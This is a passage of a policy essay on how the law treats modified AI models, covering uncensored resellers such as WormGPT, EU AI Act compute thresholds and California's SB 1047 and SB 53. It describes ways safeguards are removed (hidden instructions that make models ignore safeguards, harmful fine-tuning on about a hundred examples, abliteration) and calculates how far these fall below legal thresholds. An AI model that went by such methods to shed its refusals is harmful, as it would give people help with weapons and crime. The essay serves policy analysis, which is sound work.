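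A person who cannot run a large model can pay someone else to do it. Venice.ai, an American company, openly sells access to several models, including an "uncensored" one, and presents this as a matter of privacy and free speech. Criminals have sold similar services under names such as WormGPT, which appeared on hacking forums in 2023. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two later products with that name. One ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open model from Mistral. The sellers seemed to rely on hidden instructions to make the models ignore their safeguards.

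xAI can close the account of a seller who resells Grok, but Mistral cannot withdraw a copy of Mixtral from somebody else's computer. It is still easier to act against a person selling access to Mixtral than to remove the file, because sellers need customers, a way to take payment and usually a web address, which payment companies and the police can act on. A law could require commercial sellers to block requests for help with weapons, much as the law regulates sellers of chemicals, without restricting what people run at home.

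### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Union's AI Act puts its main duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", normally the developer that first puts the model on the market. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

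Harmful fine-tuning uses almost none of that. For training of the ordinary kind, a common estimate of the number of calculations is

*C* ≈ 6*NT*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *T* the number of tokens that the model processes. Fine-tuning all the weights leaves *N* unchanged, so comparing the two computing totals only requires comparing the tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which puts the threshold at about 5 trillion. A hundred harmful examples of 500 tokens each, used five times over, come to 250,000 tokens. That is one twenty-millionth of the threshold. Abliteration needs no training at all.

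If the modifier does not know how much computing power the original model took, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², for other general-purpose models. By the formula above, training a 70-billion-weight model on the 250,000 tokens in the example would take about 10¹⁷ calculations. Even the lower threshold is more than 300,000 times that.

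Computing power is a bad measure of how much safety someone has removed from a model, though it is a reasonable measure of how much a company has added to the model's abilities. The Commission calls its threshold indicative, so it might in principle pursue someone whose modification fell below the threshold but clearly increased systemic risk. Like licensors, it would then face the problem that many people who publish modified models use pseudonyms.

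A modifier who crosses the threshold must document only the modification and the new training data, not the whole original model. The duties are much heavier if the original model had systemic risk, because the modifier must then assess and reduce that risk. A company that turns a general model into part of a high-risk product, such as software for screening job applicants, can also become the provider of that product under separate rules, however little computing it used.

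The Act can do more before a model is released. Developers that publish the weights of a model with systemic risk must still assess and reduce that risk, even though the Act excuses other open models from some paperwork. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could press them to show, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss-120b, what a model can do once someone has removed its refusals. The Act exempts systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes.

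A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, took a different approach to modified models. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care that neither the originals nor modified copies enabled catastrophic harm. The original developer would have remained responsible for copies that other people fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and cost more than $10 million, in which case responsibility would have passed to the modifier. Opponents argued that no developer could promise that modified copies would not enable such harm, and that the bill would end the release of strong open models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

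SB 53, which California passed the following year, requires less. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it counts later fine-tuning by the developer towards that total. Its strictest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These duties therefore don't cover an amateur who removes a model's safeguards on a rented GPU.
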